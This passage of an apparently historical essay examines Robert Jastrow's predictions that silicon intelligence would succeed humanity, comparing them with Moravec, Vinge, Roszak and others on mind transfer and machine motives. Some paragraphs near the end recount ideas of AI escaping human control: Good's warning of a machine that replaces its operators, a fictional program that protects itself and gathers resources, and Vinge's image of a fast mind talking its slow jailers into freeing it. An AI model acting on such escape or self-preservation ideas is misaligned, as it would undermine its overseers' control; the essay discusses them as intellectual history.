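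Jastrow's expectation that humans would supply the intuition has held up best so far. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. People's advantage may not last, since even Samuel's program picked up some of the experts' unspoken knowledge by studying their games. Training a model to choose promising research is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

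## Replacement, mind transfer and the response of later writers

Jastrow's prediction of a successor covers three futures. In one, people and computers live together permanently and need each other, a symbiosis he took from Kemeny. In another, machines with minds of their own replace people. In a third, human minds carry on inside machines. He moved between them as if they were one prediction, but they differ in whether any human being survives.

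### Partnership or replacement

A symbiosis protects people only as long as the machines depend on them. A machine more intelligent than the human caretakers in Jastrow's *Time* essay could presumably learn to maintain itself and build the next generation. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted that robots of the 2030s would be able to follow instructions such as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot". People would then still depend on computers that no longer depended on them. Jastrow told Ballad that the partnership might last, but he gave no reason why it would continue once the machines could do without people.

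Jastrow's comparison with mammals and dinosaurs, in the interview on Afflictor, is less reassuring than he intended. The mammals fought no war, but birds are the only dinosaurs left. Mammals also did not descend from dinosaurs, so the comparison does not present silicon intelligence as our offspring. In his other comparison, with *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, the newer species does arise from the older one.

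The newer brain that would join the human cortex in *The Enchanted Loom* may offer people less than it seems to. Jastrow described the cortex as "usually master over the old brain". If the newer brain mastered the cortex in the same way, human reason would become like reptile instinct today, still active but mostly overruled.

### The scientist who enters a computer

Only mind transfer offers individuals a way to live on. In the passage Roszak quotes, "a bold scientist" taps the contents of his mind and moves them into a computer. Jastrow reasoned that because "mind is the essence of being", the scientist now lives in the computer. He expected such transfers to produce "a race of immortals".

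Suppose the equipment reads the scientist's brain without harming it. The computer starts up with all his memories, opinions and plans, and announces that the transfer has worked. But the scientist is still there, and he also remembers everything up to the scan. He and the computer both claim to be the person who walked in that morning.

Jastrow's premise does not settle which of them is right. Even if mind is the essence of a person and the body is irrelevant, the two minds are exactly alike at the moment of copying, so each has an equal claim. They cannot both be the original scientist, because then they would be one individual. They are clearly two, since someone could switch off the computer and the scientist would go on living. The premise defines what kind of thing a person is, but deciding which of two such things is a particular person requires a further rule, which the passage does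 not give.

The word "transfer" makes the problem easy to miss because it suggests that the original is emptied, as a jug is when its water is poured into a glass. Gould likewise described Jastrow's mortal as "emptying" his experience into a machine. But computers copy information, and erasing the original is a separate step. If the scan had destroyed the scientist's brain, it would be more natural to call the computer the scientist, since no other candidate would remain. But the computer would be in exactly the same state either way, so it is hard to see how killing the man in the chair could turn the machine into him.

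In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) imagined a procedure that feels much less like copying. A robot surgeon operates on a conscious patient, scanning the top few millimetres of the brain and writing a program that imitates the tissue. The patient can repeatedly press a button that temporarily replaces the tissue with the program, to check that nothing feels different. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the abandoned body dies, but the patient, who has never lost consciousness, sees through a new pair of eyes.

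There is only one patient throughout, so the question of which one is real does not arise. The surgeon still copies the tissue before discarding it, but in small pieces. Moravec specified that each layer of tissue keeps reacting as before when the program takes over, and only its output is ignored. Once the whole program is running, anyone can duplicate it.

Moravec accepted this. He described sending a mind to explore a neutron star while the original stays active at home, which would create "two separate versions of you". In *The Age of Robots*, he suggested that voters might let one copy of a person stay on Earth, altered to prefer staying, while a bolder copy left for space. He expected people to merge memories with their copies and with each other, until the ideas of life, death and identity lost their present meaning.

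### Is the body dispensable?

Roszak's more basic objection was that Jastrow had simply assumed a person could lose the body and keep the same identity. Roszak called this "high tech Manicheanism", after an ancient religion that regarded matter as a prison for the spirit. He traced the idea from Pythagoras and Plato to Descartes, who separated the thinking mind from matter. He suspected that it came from a fear of death and a wish to escape the physical side of life, including sex.

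A fear of death would not make Jastrow wrong, but Roszak was right that an argument was missing. One possible argument is that a person is a pattern of mental activity. Charles Rubin quotes Moravec's statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003): "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." A person with an artificial heart is still the same person, and perhaps this would also be true of someone whose brain tissue was replaced by a device that does the same job.

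Someone can hold this view without treating the body as worthless. Moravec placed the pattern in "my head and body", so a good copy would have to include whatever the body adds to a person's mental life. Roszak himself mentions the physicist Frank Tipler, who expected people in a simulation to experience their simulated bodies as solid.

On the pattern view, both the scientist who was copied and the machine continue the original person, and they become different people as their experiences diverge. This means giving up the assumption that a person can have only one future. The view may be the best available defence of mind transfer, but the scientist who was copied will still grow old and die.

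Jastrow would have trouble using this defence, because he said silicon life would have no human emotions. In the book he traced anger, fear, sexual desire and parental affection to the old brain. If the scientist transferred only the contents of his cortex, he would leave behind a large part of his pattern. If he transferred everything, the computer would have the "large baggage of emotions" that Jastrow told Ballad silicon beings would lack.

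Rubin doubted that even a perfect copy would remain the same person for long, because a mind that thought far faster and never forgot anything would develop different abilities and interests. Its connection to the original person might be as weak as an adult's connection to the baby in an old photograph. A defender of the pattern view can reply that people already change a great deal between 16 and 45. But Moravec conceded much of the point in a passage Rubin quotes. He called mind transfer a "temporary defense" against the worst of death, because competition would force people to replace parts of themselves until they were completely changed. Jastrow promised the scientist more when he claimed that silicon life "could live forever."

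### What the machines would want

When Ballad asked what purpose the new beings would have, Jastrow admitted he did not know what their "kicks" would be. He guessed they would feel something like our delight in music, art and design, and would search for "order and harmony in the universe", perhaps driven by curiosity.

He did not say directly why such beings would live in peace with humans, but his account of emotion suggests that a machine without humans' evolutionary history would have no inherited reason to fight. He told Ballad that people's musical and verbal perceptions had evolved because they helped our ancestors survive on the African savannah, and that traits selected there had nothing to do with present needs. In the book he placed aggression in the hypothalamus, a part of the old brain.

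The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge saw some merit in this idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". If so, Jastrow's peaceful machines would be the ones without human minds in them, because the bold scientist who transferred his mind to a machine would bring the old brain with him.

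Jastrow had already weakened this case for peace in the *Time* essay, where he accepted that programmers could give machines useful drives, such as the will to win at checkers. Businesses and armies might also want machines with a will to win, so the machines' motives would depend on what their builders wanted, and being made of silicon would not make them peaceful.

Even a machine whose only goal was to make discoveries could come into conflict with people, because it would need electricity, materials and computing power that people also use. Other writers had considered the problem of machine motives before Jastrow gave his interview. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, including I. J. Good's advice from 1959 that machines should have "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good warned that people might not be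 able to switch off a very intelligent machine, because it could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He wanted people to watch its motivation as they would a politician's. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), also on the timeline, a program starts to protect itself and acquire resources as a means to its other goals.

Good also raised the possibility that machines cannot be conscious but might still replace people and run a complex society with "no one there to be interested". Jastrow called the succession "the next stage of perfection", but much of what attracted him to it depended on the machines enjoying music, order and discovery, which they could not do without consciousness.

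### Moravec and Vinge on succession

Moravec also welcomed machine descendants, and in *The Age of Robots* he wrote that humanity might produce "a worthy successor". But he was less content than Jastrow to only watch. In *After Life*, he said it would be disappointing to be "grandly upstaged" by machines that had to explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. He wanted mind transfer so that people could take part. He thought machines would surpass biological humans in any case, but individuals could keep up by becoming machines themselves.

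Moravec also gave much more thought to what could go wrong. In *The Age of Robots*, he imagined robots doing nearly all the work while people lived on taxes from robot companies, in a "long, comfortable retirement" for the whole species. Only humans would vote. Every company would have laws built into its software, including a duty to help suppress any company that broke them. People who wanted to become machines without limits would have to give up their legal rights as humans and leave Earth. In space, beyond the control of human voters, anyone who failed to keep up with the neighbours was "likely to be eaten". He thought this might routinely happen to people who waited too long before leaving.

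In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec says outright that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He still wanted to hurry, because he expected a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster sooner or later, and thought a more capable civilisation would have a better chance of surviving it. He thought the succession was worth the danger, whereas Jastrow hardly mentioned any danger.

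Vinge was far more worried. He denied that a machine much more intelligent than people would be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Jastrow would have agreed, since he did not expect the successor to remain a servant. But Vinge considered human extinction a real possibility and thought there might be worse outcomes, which he compared to the ways people treat animals.

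He also doubted that people could keep such a machine under control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would set them free. He argued that strict built-in rules would not solve the problem, because they would make a machine less capable than those without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Moravec's plan is vulnerable to this objection, because his law-abiding companies would have to stay strong enough to suppress any rival that had dropped the rules.

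The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that "humans themselves would become their own successors", while those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. He had doubts even about this, because a mind that never grew would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, and one that kept growing might lose all fellow feeling for the person it had once been.

### Who cites Jastrow

Moravec and Vinge share several of Jastrow's ideas, but they did not necessarily get them from him. Vinge refers to developments that people had thought might take "a million years", Jastrow's figure for the evolution of the new species, but this is a common round number and Vinge names nobody. Similarly, Jastrow's phrase "ultra-intelligent machines" resembles Good's "ultraintelligent machine", but the *Time* essay does not mention Good.

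Citations are better evidence. The table includes another history, Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019), which is about the religious side of predictions about AI.

| Text | Subject | Names Jastrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Gould, 1982 | Review of *The Enchanted Loom* | Yes |
| Moravec, *After Life*, 1989 | Robots and mind transfer | No |
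| Moravec, *The Age of Robots*, 1993 | Robots as successors | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence and its dangers | No |
| Roszak, 2000 | The wish to escape the body | Yes |
| Rubin, 2003 | Case against replacing humans | No |
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | Timeline of ideas about AI risk | No |
| Geraci and Robinson, 2019 | AI and religious ideas of the end of the world | No |

The writers who do name Jastrow use different parts of his work. Gould focused mainly on the argument from fossils. Roszak wrote only about mind transfer and considered Jastrow "among the first to predict the advent of disembodied intelligence". The blogger at Afflictor called him "a staunch supporter of the Singularity". The label fits him poorly because Vinge used the word for a sudden runaway in which machines create still more intelligent machines, whereas Jastrow's computers relied on people to build them.

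*After Life* has no bibliography, so Jastrow's absence from it reveals little about what Moravec had read. His absence from Vinge's list of thirty sources is more informative, because Vinge evidently tried to give credit. Vinge cited Good and Moravec, and he asked readers to help him find a reference he had lost.

Muehlhauser's timeline covers only new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophic risk. It leaves out ideas that concern only whether AI is possible or when it will arrive, which excludes Jastrow's forecast that computers would match the human brain. Jastrow also predicted that silicon intelligence would succeed humanity, but he did not present this as a risk, and the timeline already credits Butler with the idea in 1863. Muehlhauser also suggested that the earliest popular discussion of machine superintelligence might be in Christopher Evans's bestseller *The Mighty Micro* (1979).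 Jastrow's essay had appeared the year before in *Time*, a magazine with a very large readership.

Geraci and Robinson describe a movement they call Apocalyptic AI. Its members divide the world into mind and body, feel held back by their slow, mortal brains, and look forward to a new world where people have moved their minds into machines. Jastrow's scientist, freed from "the weakness of the mortal flesh", would make a good example of this thinking, but Geraci and Robinson credit Moravec with the main ideas and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with making them popular. Their account is only a few pages long and does not establish whether Kurzweil had read Jastrow.
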